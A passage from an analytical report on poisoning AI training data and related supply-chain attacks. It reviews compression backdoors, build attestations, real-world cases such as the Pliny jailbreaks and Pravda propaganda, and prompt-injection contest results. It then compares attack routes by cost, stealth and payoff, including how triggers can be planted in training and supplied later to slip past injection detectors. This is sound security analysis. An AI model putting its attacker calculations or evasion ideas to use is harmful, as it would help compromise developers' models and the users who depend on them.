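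The copies can still be reproduced if enough details are known. In a trial with four repositories, Liu and Tsai could not reproduce any of the main 4-bit files from the published details alone. When they supplied two missing details, a compiler setting and the exact compression recipe, they reproduced seven of eight files bit for bit. Publishing those details would take almost no effort.

If people who compress models signed their files, users would know who made them, but someone who planted a backdoor during compression could also sign. Repeating the compression would expose that backdoor, but not one already in the original weights, including one that compression activates. Compression activated such a backdoor in one of Chen and colleagues' models.

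### Miasma and the limits of build records

Software developers have used similar schemes for longer, and attackers tested them twice in 2026. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a standard for signed records, called attestations, of how software was built. At Level 2, a hosted build service produces an authenticated record. Level 3 also requires the service to isolate builds, so that one build can't contaminate another or reach the signing key.

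In May 2026, attackers got malicious code into the build process of TanStack, a set of JavaScript tools. They stole an identity token from the build machine's memory and published 84 malicious package files with valid attestations (SLSA, 2026). The code was a worm, and it spread to more than 170 packages, including some from the AI company Mistral. Some reports called the attestations Level 3, but SLSA says the build service didn't meet that level's isolation rules, and that a service that met them would have blocked the attack. SLSA has an interest in that conclusion, but the attack did break the specific rules it cites.

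A related worm, Miasma, appeared on June 1 in JavaScript packages from the software company Red Hat. Wiz's *Miasma* (2026) traced it to an employee's compromised GitHub account, which the attacker used to add code without review. That code requested an identity token and published infected packages with valid attestations. Microsoft (2026) also found authentic provenance signatures across 32 packages and more than 90 versions.

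Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-006 Supply chain compromise of @redhat-cloud-services npm packages* (2026) confirms that the account was compromised and the number of packages, but doesn't mention attestations. It attributes the compromise to an infected code editor extension and reports that no Red Hat product shipped with the packages.

The reports about valid attestations are therefore correct, though it is misleading to say that Miasma spread through the attestations. The worm spread by stealing credentials and republishing other packages, and the attestations did not mark the infected versions as suspicious. They were mostly accurate about where the code had been built, but they couldn't establish whether the project's maintainers had intended to build it.

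Users who accepted only packages built from a repository's main branch would probably have rejected Miasma's packages, since Wiz found the malicious code on oddly named side branches. The same rule would have let TanStack's packages through, because their attestations named the main branch. SLSA points out that the TanStack build runs ended in failure despite publishing packages, and that an alert for this could have exposed the attack within minutes.

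A company that automatically signs whatever its training program produces has the same weakness, although neither case involved tampering with a model's training. One of the best remedies for software is to have independent groups rebuild it from the same source and compare the results, but nobody can yet do this reliably for a large training run.

### Security levels, guidance and law

The best-known security standard for model weights was written with theft in mind. RAND, a US research organization, published *Securing AI Model Weights* in 2024, with levels based on the attacker a company should be able to withstand. Banerjee and Aarne summarize the upper three:

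| Level | Attacker | People | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | About 10 | Up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | About 100, for a year | Up to $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | About 1,000, for several years | Up to $1 billion |

Many protections against theft also make tampering harder, since an intruder has to get in either way, but some help only against theft. For example, a limit on how much data can leave the network makes it difficult to steal a file of several hundred gigabytes, but it doesn't stop 250 poisoned documents, perhaps two megabytes of text, from coming in.

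Governments have paid more direct attention to data. In May 2025, US security agencies and their counterparts in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom issued *AI Data Security*, voluntary guidance that recommends tracking where data came from, verifying its integrity and signing trusted revisions.

The EU's AI Act is binding. Article 15 requires high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, to include measures against data poisoning and tampering with pretrained components "where appropriate", but it doesn't prescribe particular controls. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the requirements for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

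### Attack exercises and the cost of controls

Banerjee and Aarne, who wrote their report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a US think tank, want the US government to do more. One of their proposals is for NIST to extend RAND's levels to include protections against tampering instead of creating a separate standard. The framework would be voluntary and would cover data records, approval rules and insider monitoring during development. After release, it would cover ways to prove to users which model and system prompt they are getting.

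They also propose exercises in which experts attack AI companies with permission. Intelligence agencies would try to break into the infrastructure, while specialist security firms with various levels of access would try to plant behavior in models. The program would start with one or two volunteer companies and could become mandatory by the third year for developers with large federal contracts. The precedent is a 1997 military exercise in which a team using only publicly available tools exposed serious weaknesses in US defenses.

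The firms would work on a copy of the training system, because corrupting a real run could waste millions of dollars. Banerjee and Aarne aren't sure that a copy would be realistic enough. They also aren't sure how to test pretraining poison, which has to survive every later stage of training before anyone knows whether it worked. So these exercises would probably reveal more about attacks by insiders and intruders than about attacks through poisoned web pages.

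The main objection is that these controls slow down work. Banerjee and Aarne concede that many of their controls impose "significant productivity taxes" and that this keeps companies from adopting them. A voluntary framework doesn't remove that problem, although the two hope government purchasing would reward companies that comply.

The objection that these controls are too burdensome is much stronger for some than for others. Saving every training step could take petabytes, and dividing knowledge of the filters among staff slows down the people who have to improve them. Signing checkpoints and checking them at load time is a small burden by comparison. Requiring a second person to approve changes to post-training data also seems practical, since those datasets are small and change less often than code. If the approver reads a random 5% of a file with 100 poisoned examples, the chance of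 seeing at least one is more than 99%, though the approver may not recognize it as poisoned.

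## Whether such attacks have happened outside the laboratory

Many articles state that attackers have already poisoned AI models, but they use the word "poisoning" for several different things. Four tests help to tell them apart:

1. Somebody deliberately tried to change a model.
2. The material entered the model's training.
3. The model behaves differently because of it.
4. Harm followed.

Candidates most often fail the second test. Many chatbots now search the web before they answer, so a false answer may come from a page only a day old. That is an inference-time attack, and the operator can stop it by blocking the site. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) points out that no such remedy exists for text a model has already learned from. To find out whether a false answer came from search or from training, a researcher can switch off the search tool, or ask a model that finished training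 before the text appeared.

### Pliny's jailbreaks in DeepSeek R1 and Grok 4

The best-known candidate involves Pliny the Liberator, a pseudonymous jailbreaker whose public GitHub collection has prompts for more than 25 models. In January 2025, Marco Figueroa of the bug-bounty program 0DIN drew attention to a request that made DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, drop its restrictions. The request asked R1 to look into what Pliny had said about freeing AI models and then free itself. In *Poison in the Pipeline*, Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator (2025) report that the request worked without an internet connection. They conclude that DeepSeek had trained R1 on the GitHub collection, and they call this a real case of data poisoning.

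Pliny's text was probably in R1's training data, since it was public and popular. It is less clear that the text caused the failure. The request is itself a jailbreak attempt and might have worked just as well with another name in it. Figueroa and Pliny don't report testing other names, and their account includes no confirmation from DeepSeek.

Banerjee and Aarne present the case as a successful backdoor and as proof that such attacks are already happening. Their claim seems too strong, because Figueroa and Pliny never state that Pliny published the collection to influence training. Pliny did claim to have "seeded" text on the internet months before another jailbreak, according to The Stack, a technology news site. But the target of that jailbreak, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-Max, fetched the text with its search tool.

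In his own essay, Banerjee uses a different example, xAI's Grok 4. A very short prompt containing Pliny's name was enough to remove the model's restrictions. Banerjee attributes this to training on X posts full of Pliny's jailbreaks. He describes the effect as unintended and knows of no evidence that Pliny has secretly poisoned public repositories. If he is right about the cause, enough of these posts got through a commercial developer's data pipeline to create a working backdoor by accident, and someone could presumably do the same on purpose.

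Live search could also explain it. In a statement that Willison (2025) quotes, xAI said that Grok 4 searched the internet when users asked for its surname, and picked up a viral meme in which it called itself "MechaHitler". A model that looks up its own surname might well look up Pliny, and Banerjee doesn't mention a test with search switched off. (Other Grok scandals involved neither training nor search, since xAI traced them to changes in the chatbot's instructions.)

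### The Pravda network and live search

Russia's Pravda network is a group of roughly 150 pro-Kremlin websites. In *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) of NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024 and that ten leading chatbots repeated its false claims 33% of the time. People hardly read these articles. According to The Decoder, one of the sites had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day, so the network plausibly publishes them mainly for machines.

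Sadeghi and Blachez also quote John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist in Moscow, who told Russian officials that "we can actually change worldwide AI". His remark shows that people in those circles had the idea, but not that it worked. NewsGuard's summary describes the network as infiltrating chatbots' "retrieved data", which means search results, not training data.

A smaller study, *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found much less cause for concern. In April 2025, its researchers put 13 questions to four chatbots, asking each question four times in each of two countries. Only 21 of the 416 answers (5%) supported the false claim in the question. Researchers can also look for the network's influence by counting citations of its sites.

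| Type of question | Answers | Answers citing a Pravda site |
|---|---|---|
| Widely debunked claims | 96 | 0 |
| NewsGuard's questions | 160 | 14 |
| Very specific claims found in Pravda articles | 160 | 20 |

Only four of those 34 answers used the Pravda link to support the claim. The researchers blame data voids, subjects with so little reliable coverage that a search turns up whatever exists. They also criticize NewsGuard for not releasing its full set of questions and for counting answers that flagged a claim as disinformation together with answers that repeated it.

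The data-void explanation doesn't rule out manipulation, since a propagandist can pick obscure subjects on purpose, and the researchers accept that someone may create a void artificially. The study also can't show much about training, because a link to a Pravda site suggests that the chatbot searched the web, while a chatbot that had learned the same claim in training could repeat it without any link.

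More recent studies also point to search. Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies (2026), in *LLM grooming, measured*, analyzed 18,263 answers that four AI assistants gave about Latvia's 2026 election. Answers in Russian cited sources that hostile states own or influence 34.6% of the time, compared with 9.8% in English and 4.0% in Latvian. Most of those citations were to openly Russian state media and institutions, and only 1% were to the Pravda network. The share of hostile sources didn't rise before the election, so the researchers attribute it mostly to the way assistants choose sources. They also found hostile sources most often on well-documented subjects, which counts against the data-void explanation.

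The British think tank Demos looked at 3,000 answers from five models in 2026 and found that about one in six supported claims from a Russian outfit under EU sanctions. The Demos researchers, too, were concerned with false material on respectable-looking sites that chatbots find by searching.

### State propaganda in training data

Pravda articles have at least reached the raw material for training. DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, found 37 English-language Pravda articles in Common Crawl in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. If filtering and deduplication removed these at the average rate for Olmo 3's web pages, about 1,500 would remain. That is more than the 250 documents that planted a backdoor in the laboratory, but that backdoor only made the model produce gibberish, while training data contains a great deal of ordinary reporting that would work against a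 false claim about Ukraine.

DFRLab couldn't test whether any model had learned from the Pravda articles. It used Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model whose training data ends in December 2023, before most of the articles were published. Instead, it gave the model the openings of older propaganda articles to see whether it would reproduce the rest. The model reproduced almost word for word a 2023 article by the Russian state broadcaster RT about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine, which Common Crawl had saved at least 17 times. It reproduced nothing from a site run by Doppelgänger, another Russian influence operation, even though Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 of that site's pages. An article's presence in Common Crawl is therefore a poor guide to whether a model learns it. Reproducing an article also doesn't show that a model will repeat its claims when answering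 questions, and DFRLab didn't test whether the model gave worse answers about Ukraine.

The strongest evidence that state propaganda changes models comes from China. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared a public collection of Chinese web text with articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the collection, shared long passages with those articles. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share was as high as 24%. Commercial models could complete 3% to 10% of the articles' most distinctive phrases, so the models had probably trained on the articles.

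The team then further pretrained Llama 2, a 13-billion-parameter model, on such articles. After 6,400 articles, the model's answers in Chinese were more favorable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80% of the time, where 50% would mean no change. Ordinary Chinese web text had a similar but weaker effect. In commercial models, human raters found the Chinese answer to a political question more favorable than the English one in 75.3% of comparisons, Waight and colleagues report on the project's website.

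Waight and colleagues acknowledge that each result could have another explanation, but they think state media best explains the results together. They believe the influence has so far been unintentional, because the Chinese state wrote these articles to persuade human readers. Such influence is not an attack, but it suggests that a deliberate attack could work if a state produced enough text.

Some developers already filter such material out of their training data. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes removing web domains under EU sanctions, including the Pravda network's. That should exclude Pravda's own sites, but it would do little about copies elsewhere. In the Chinese collection, for example, only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site.

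### Poisoning as protest

Protesters are the easiest attackers to identify because they announce what they are doing. The people behind Poison Fountain, the project that offers website owners faulty code to feed to crawlers, state that they "want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". Landymore adds that its members reportedly work for major US AI companies. Artists have had similar tools for longer, such as Nightshade, which subtly alters a picture in ways meant to disrupt any image generator trained on it. Artists mostly use these tools to stop companies from copying their work, which is closer to self-defense than to sabotage.

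It is hard to tell whether any of this has affected a commercial model. When Landymore wrote about Poison Fountain, a week after its launch, it was unclear how many sites would take part or whether companies could easily filter out the code. To measure the damage, someone would have to train two otherwise identical models, one with the protesters' material and one without. Only the developer could do that for a large commercial model, and it has little reason to publish the result. The effect may also be small, because the damage from this kind of poison depends on its share of the data.

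The protesters' visible successes also appear to have come through search rather than training. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) reports that a Reddit group devoted to poisoning AI systems gained 46,000 followers between January and August 2026, and that such groups once got the claim that Donald Trump had died of rabies into DuckDuckGo's AI search summary.

Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data* is an even clearer example of this confusion. It quotes a journalist who spent 20 minutes making a web page that ranked him as the world's best hot-dog-eating technology reporter. Leading chatbots were repeating the claim less than 24 hours later, which is far too soon for them to have been trained on the page, despite the article's title.

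### Model files that run code

A more ordinary danger for people who download models is that some model files can run commands as soon as someone loads them. These files use pickle, a format the Python programming language uses to save data. An attacker can use this to steal passwords or install other software, even if the weights are sound and the victim never prompts the model.

Vectra AI, which sells security products, claims in *Data poisoning* that poisoning is "no longer theoretical". It cites malware that researchers found in May 2026 in the top-trending model repository on Hugging Face. The example doesn't support the claim, because the malware was an attack on the people who downloaded it and no model was trained on it.

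Malicious code in a model file can also tamper with the model's weights. Trail of Bits' *Exploiting ML models with pickle file attacks* (2024) demonstrated a file whose added code changes a small part of a harmless model's weights during loading, so that the model claims that drinking bleach cures the flu. The code can also check the computer's time zone first and poison the model only in certain places. A file format that can store only numbers prevents all attacks that rely on code in the file, but it doesn't remove a backdoor that the model learned in training.

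### The candidates against the four tests

| Candidate | Deliberate? | Entered training? | Changed the model? | Harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pliny and DeepSeek R1 | Unclear | Probably | Possibly | None reported |
| Pliny and Grok 4 | No, according to Banerjee | Possibly | Possibly, but search could explain it | None reported |
| Pravda network | Probably | Reached Common Crawl; use in training unknown | Not shown | Not shown |
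| Chinese state media | Not aimed at models | Yes | Probably | More favorable answers about the government |
| Poison Fountain | Yes | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Hot-dog and rabies claims | Yes | No sign of it | No, they changed search results | Trivial |
| Malware on Hugging Face | Yes | No | No | Possible for anyone who loaded it |
| ByteDance intern | Yes, the company alleges | Yes, through training code | Disrupted a project; no planted behavior reported | Lost work |

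No candidate clearly passes all four tests. If the allegations are true, the ByteDance case comes closest, but it involved an insider sabotaging a research project, and no planted behavior reached users.

### Few attacks, or few detected

The simplest explanation for such a short list is that hardly anyone has tried. The other is that people have tried and nobody noticed. Suppose that $n$ attacks have succeeded and that each had a chance $d$ of becoming public, independently of the others. The probability that none has become public is

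$$(1-d)^n.$$

If half of all successful attacks became public, the chance of ten all staying secret would be about 1 in 1,000. If only one in twenty became public, the chance would be 60% for ten attacks and 8% for fifty. The absence of public cases is therefore good evidence that there haven't been many noticeable attacks, such as a bias that shows in every conversation, but weak evidence that there haven't been a few subtle ones, such as a backdoor triggered only by one company's file names.

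Banerjee also raises the problem of survivorship bias. He lists two known cases of states sabotaging rivals' technology: Stuxnet, which damaged Iranian centrifuges while operators saw normal readings, and a CIA operation that passed flawed nuclear designs to Iran. He argues that the most successful operations stay secret, because victims don't like to admit them and attackers have no reason to advertise. This is fair, but both of his examples became public despite the efforts of very capable agencies to hide them. An attack on a model that millions of people use would also leave evidence in every copy of the weights.

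Researchers regularly find malicious code in software packages and model repositories, so attackers are active in the places where they could also distribute backdoored weights. They may prefer malware because it works immediately. But scanners are much better at detecting malicious code than malicious learned behavior, so even if both kinds of attack were equally common, researchers would find far more malware.

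The tests are also biased toward the answer "not shown", because only the developer knows for certain what went into a closed model's training, and a company that finds and deletes a poisoned batch may never mention it. Outsiders would therefore see almost none of the failed attempts, and there could be many.

It seems likely that attempts to influence training are already common but rarely succeed. The protesters admit to theirs, and Pravda's publishing makes little sense unless it is meant to influence training. The record is much less reassuring about narrow backdoors planted by a state or an insider, because such attacks would be the least likely to appear in it.

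## Cost, stealth and payoff compared with attacking a finished model

Another possible reason so few training-time attacks are on record is that finished models are easier to attack. Someone who wants a forbidden answer from a chatbot can jailbreak it, or download an open-weight model and train it not to refuse, and would gain very little by poisoning a future model. Prompt injection is a closer substitute for poisoning because it turns someone else's agent against its user, which is also the purpose of most agent backdoors.

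### How hard finished models are to attack

The best data on human effort comes from a public contest run by the security company Gray Swan. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models. An attack usually counted only if the agent did something harmful and its final reply gave the user no sign of it. Participants succeeded 8,648 times, or about once in 31 attempts. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The prizes totaled $40,000, or less than $5 per success, but that figure doesn't account for the time of participants who won nothing.

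Participants saw each response immediately and could revise the attack before submitting it. They could also read the agent's conversation so far and knew exactly which action to aim for. Real attackers would usually have to discover this information themselves, so Dziemian and colleagues treat the measured success rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks.

Automated attackers can do much better than people. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that an attacking model succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios in a copy of this contest, compared with 13% for humans. OpenAI used about as much computation on the attacker as on some of its largest post-training runs and keeps it private, so few attackers could match it. But university researchers got high success rates with an attacking model of only 4 billion parameters. In *Climbing the Hill*, Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026) report success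 within ten tries on 93.8% of test cases against GPT-5.6-Luna, 45.0% against GPT-5.6-Terra and 47.3% against GPT-6-Luna, which their attacker had never trained on.

Retrying helps less than the single-try success rate suggests. Against GPT-5.6-Terra, a single try worked 18.3% of the time, and ten tries succeeded on 45% of test cases. If every case had been equally vulnerable, ten tries would have succeeded on 87%, so some cases must be much harder than others.

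Results for the most robust models depend heavily on the attacker. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports that attacks collected from Gray Swan's contests worked 0.1% of the time on a single try and 1.0% within 15 tries. Within 15 tries, they worked 24% to 53% of the time on most models from other developers. Gray Swan also trained an automated attacker on 40 coding scenarios and let it try each one 200 times. It succeeded in 56.9% of attempts without Anthropic's detectors for injected instructions and 12.8% with them. Even with the detectors, at least one attempt worked in 36 of the 40 scenarios.

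Without detectors, every successful attack was against an older model that takes over when a safety classifier blocks a request. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. Anthropic also points out that real attackers don't know the target's setup this well and that repeated attempts make attackers easier to catch.

Universal jailbreaks, which are general ways around a model's safety rules, are also getting harder to find. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) once found one in minutes but later needed several hours, about 40 times as long, according to UKTN's *AI safeguards improving but still vulnerable, report finds* (2025). It still got past every system it tested, and in February 2026 it announced an automated way to generate universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

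### Feedback and repair

An attacker using prompt injection can retry within seconds, but one who plants poisoned text on the web has to wait for the release of a model trained on it. Claude Fable 5.1 has a knowledge cutoff of June 2026 and came out on September 1, so even text posted just before the cutoff would have taken about two months to show any effect. If the trigger then does nothing, the attacker can't tell whether a filter removed the text, the model never learned the behavior, or post-training erased it.

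Inference-time attackers are at a disadvantage because developers can respond quickly. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes one case. The company released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. Amazon researchers found a way to make it identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards, and on June 12 the US government responded with export controls that led Anthropic to suspend the model. By June 30 Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. Anthropic considered the jailbreak minor because weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, so the repair was probably fast in large part because the government was involved.

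Whole classes of attack take longer to fix. OpenAI's early automated attackers found a type of prompt injection that worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 and, several releases later, works less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol. In a post about its Atlas browser, OpenAI says it expects to work on prompt injection for years.

Poison may be much harder to repair than a jailbreak, depending on what the developer knows. If the developer knows the trigger and runs the model on its own servers, it can block inputs that contain the trigger, or train the model on examples that pair the trigger with normal behavior. That might take no longer than fixing a jailbreak. If the developer knows that poison got in but not what it does, it may have to consider retraining from scratch. The developer can't repair copies that other people have downloaded.

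Repairing the model doesn't undo what it has already done. In Banerjee and Aarne's 2028 scenario, the company discovers the backdoor in its coding agent after nine months. By then nobody can separate the safe code from the sabotaged code, so companies and agencies rewrite years of infrastructure.

### What the poisoner gains

Poisoning a model lets an attacker reach the systems that use it, even on private networks where the attacker can't send any text, provided that the victims supply the trigger themselves. Banerjee and Aarne argue that this would appeal to a state that now has to break into systems one at a time and often loses access when defenders patch them.

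Prompt injection can also reach many victims, since an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes. But it works only on agents that read the email, and any recipient who notices the attack can report it.

| | Prompt injection | Poisoned web text | Altered weights | Insider tampering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money and labor | Hours to weeks of trial and error | Thousands of posts or more | Under $100 for training, plus the work of attracting users | Little money, but a job or stolen credentials |
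| Access | Text that an agent will read | Pages that a crawler will collect | A model-sharing site | Data, code or weights |
| Delay | Seconds to days | Months | Until someone downloads the file | Weeks to months |
| Feedback | Immediate | Almost none before release | Full, on the attacker's own copy | Good, with a copy of a checkpoint |
| Reliability | 0.1% to 70% per try in the tests above | Not shown on a commercial model | Up to 100% in tests | Above 90% in some tests on small models |
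| Reach | Agents that read the text | Every copy of the model | People who download it, and some derivatives | Every copy of the model |
| Visibility | The injected text stays in logs | Public posts, then nothing until the trigger appears | A hash that differs from the original's | Access logs, if someone checks them |
| Repair | A new filter in days or weeks | Quick if the trigger is known, possibly retraining if not | Replace the file | Restore a clean copy, if there is one |

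### 1.9 million attempts for a weak backdoor

The smallest amount of pretraining poison known to have produced a working agent backdoor is the 2,500 documents that Hu and colleagues used in one experiment. At the estimated 0.13% chance that a comment on a random web page ends up in the training data, getting 2,500 of them included would take

$$\frac{2{,}500}{0.0013} \approx 1.9 \text{ million attempts}.$$

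Only 3.4% of pages have comment sections, so the attacker would actually post about 65,000 comments.

Even that may not be enough, because the documents averaged about 200 tokens and the test comments only about 50. If the total amount of text matters, the attacker needs 10,000 comments in the corpus, which takes 7.7 million attempts. If the number of separate examples matters more, 2,500 might be enough. But Hu and colleagues' documents were each written around the rule, whereas a comment sits below an article about something else, and its 37 words leave little room to explain a trigger and a command. Nobody has tested whether a model learns the rule from comments.

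The 0.13% also comes from comments that compared brands, and a spam filter might treat a comment containing a download command very differently. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* suggests that developers could strip comments before training. This would reduce the attacker's chance to nearly zero, and the attacker might never find out.

An attacker would gain little from this work. With 2,500 poisoned documents, the trigger produced the malicious command in 0.07% of single replies. Attacks from an old contest did slightly better, at 0.1%, against Claude Fable 5.1, one of the hardest targets available. The two tests used very different models, and a larger model might learn the backdoor better, as Hu and colleagues expect. But on current evidence, an outsider who can get an agent to read their text has little reason to poison its training first.

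### Expected payoff

An attacker deciding between these routes could estimate the expected payoff of a training-time attack as

$$E = V \cdot p_{\text{in}} \cdot p_{\text{learn}} \cdot p_{\text{survive}} \cdot p_{\text{hidden}} \cdot p_{\text{act}} - C.$$

$V$ is the value of success and $C$ is the cost. The five probabilities are the chances that enough poison gets in, the model learns the behavior, the behavior survives later training, nobody detects it in time, and it activates against a worthwhile target. Each is conditional on the earlier steps succeeding. For a distributor of altered weights, $p_{\text{in}}$ is the chance that a worthwhile target uses the file.

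The example below uses two assumed values of success, $1 million for one company's data and $100 million for lasting access to many companies.

| | Web poisoner | Distributor of altered weights | Insider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gets in | 0.3 (assumed) | 0.02 (assumed) | 0.9 (assumed) |
| Model learns it | 0.5 (assumed) | 1.0 (measured in easy tests) | 0.9 (assumed) |
| Survives later training | 0.5 (assumed) | 0.7 (assumed) | 0.8 (assumed) |
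| Stays hidden | 0.8 (assumed) | 0.7 (assumed) | 0.5 (assumed) |
| Activates | 0.5 (partly assumed) | 0.5 (assumed) | 0.5 (assumed) |
| Chance of success | 3% | 0.49% | 16.2% |
| Cost | $50,000 (assumed) | $1,000 (assumed) | $600,000 (assumed) |
| Payoff if success is worth $1 million | −$20,000 | +$3,900 | −$438,000 |
| Payoff if success is worth $100 million | +$2.95 million | +$489,000 | +$15.6 million |

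The web poisoner's cost is a little under a dollar per comment. The activation figure uses Hu and colleagues' 0.07% success rate and assumes that the attacker can show the trigger to agents 1,000 times, which gives $1-(1-0.0007)^{1000} \approx 0.5$. This estimate is generous to the attacker because it treats every showing as independent, whereas successes with this kind of trigger clustered on certain prompts.

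The distributor has a low chance of getting in because few people download a typical model. Almost all of the insider's cost is the risk of punishment, assumed to be a 30% chance of losing income and freedom worth $2 million.

A prompt injector targeting the same $1 million company would have about an 11% chance of success. This assumes a 50% chance that the company's agent reads the text, the measured 45% success rate within ten tries against GPT-5.6-Terra, and a 50% chance that no other safeguard stops the attack. After an assumed cost of $5,000, the expected payoff is about $107,000, and the attacker would know the result within days. Repeating the attack against 100 such companies would be worth about $10.8 million, not far below the insider's $15.6 million, though defenders would probably block the technique long before the hundredth company.

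These numbers depend heavily on the assumptions. Halving all five of the web poisoner's probabilities cuts the chance of success by a factor of 32, to about 0.1%, and the payoff when success is worth $100 million falls to about $44,000. The ranking of the routes depends less on the assumptions than the amounts do. Injection and altered weights are favored when success is worth little, because they cost less. When success is worth a lot, cost hardly matters, and the insider is favored for having a higher chance of success.

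### Supplying the trigger later

An attacker can also combine the two kinds of attack by planting a backdoor in training and later supplying the trigger through an input. Hu and colleagues' rare trigger, a meaningless string, works this way. Banerjee and Aarne suggest, in a variation on their 2028 scenario, that a state with agents inside many Western companies could have those agents put a secret phrase into chosen files. The coding model would then sabotage only those companies' code.

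Combining a backdoor with prompt injection lets the attacker control when and where the backdoor acts, and makes accidental discovery less likely. It may also get past detectors, which look for the instructions that an ordinary injection has to contain, because a trigger can be a string that means nothing to anyone else.

For outsiders, poisoning training data has so far worked less well in tests than plain injection. On the largest model Hu and colleagues trained, the injected string worked in only 1.8% of single replies, even with 500,000 poisoned documents. Yin and colleagues reached 18.3% against GPT-5.6-Terra without any poisoning. Attackers with access to agent-training data can do far better. Agents trained on Boisvert and colleagues' poisoned recordings obeyed hidden instructions in more than 90% of tests.

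The combination still has two weaknesses. First, the agent must eventually run the malicious command, so Hu and colleagues recommend checking actions before they run. Such a check doesn't depend on how the attacker persuaded the agent. Second, each use puts the trigger into the victim's logs. If the model is hosted, a defender who finds the trigger can block it for every user, and the attacker loses everything they put into the attack.

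### Which attackers would choose which route

Criminals who want money soon should prefer prompt injection or ordinary malware. These methods let them attack one victim at a time, see what fails and move on when a developer patches the flaw. Few of them would wait months for a backdoor that might not end up in the model.

Uploading altered weights costs little enough to attract criminals too, even if the chance of a large payoff is small. It makes most sense for someone who already has an audience, such as the owner of a popular account that republishes compressed models.

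Web poisoning suits people who would publish the text anyway. A propaganda network already pays for its articles to influence search results, so any effect on training is a bonus. It also suits protesters, who don't need a financial return. Both groups want effects such as bias or general damage, which don't depend on anyone presenting a trigger to the model. Web poisoning is currently a poor option for an outsider who wants an agent to run a particular command.

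A state that wants lasting, selective access to many organizations has the best reason to attack training, and it would do better to recruit an insider or steal credentials than to rely on online comments. Once it knows how the filters work, it could still use the web to deliver the poisoned data. For an employee acting alone for money, the risk would usually outweigh the likely gain, but one with a grievance or a cause may weigh the risk of prison differently.

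Better defenses at inference time would change this ranking. If most agents became as resistant to prompt injection as Claude Fable 5.1 was in the contest-based test, attacking a finished model would be much harder, and planting a backdoor would justify more effort than it does now.
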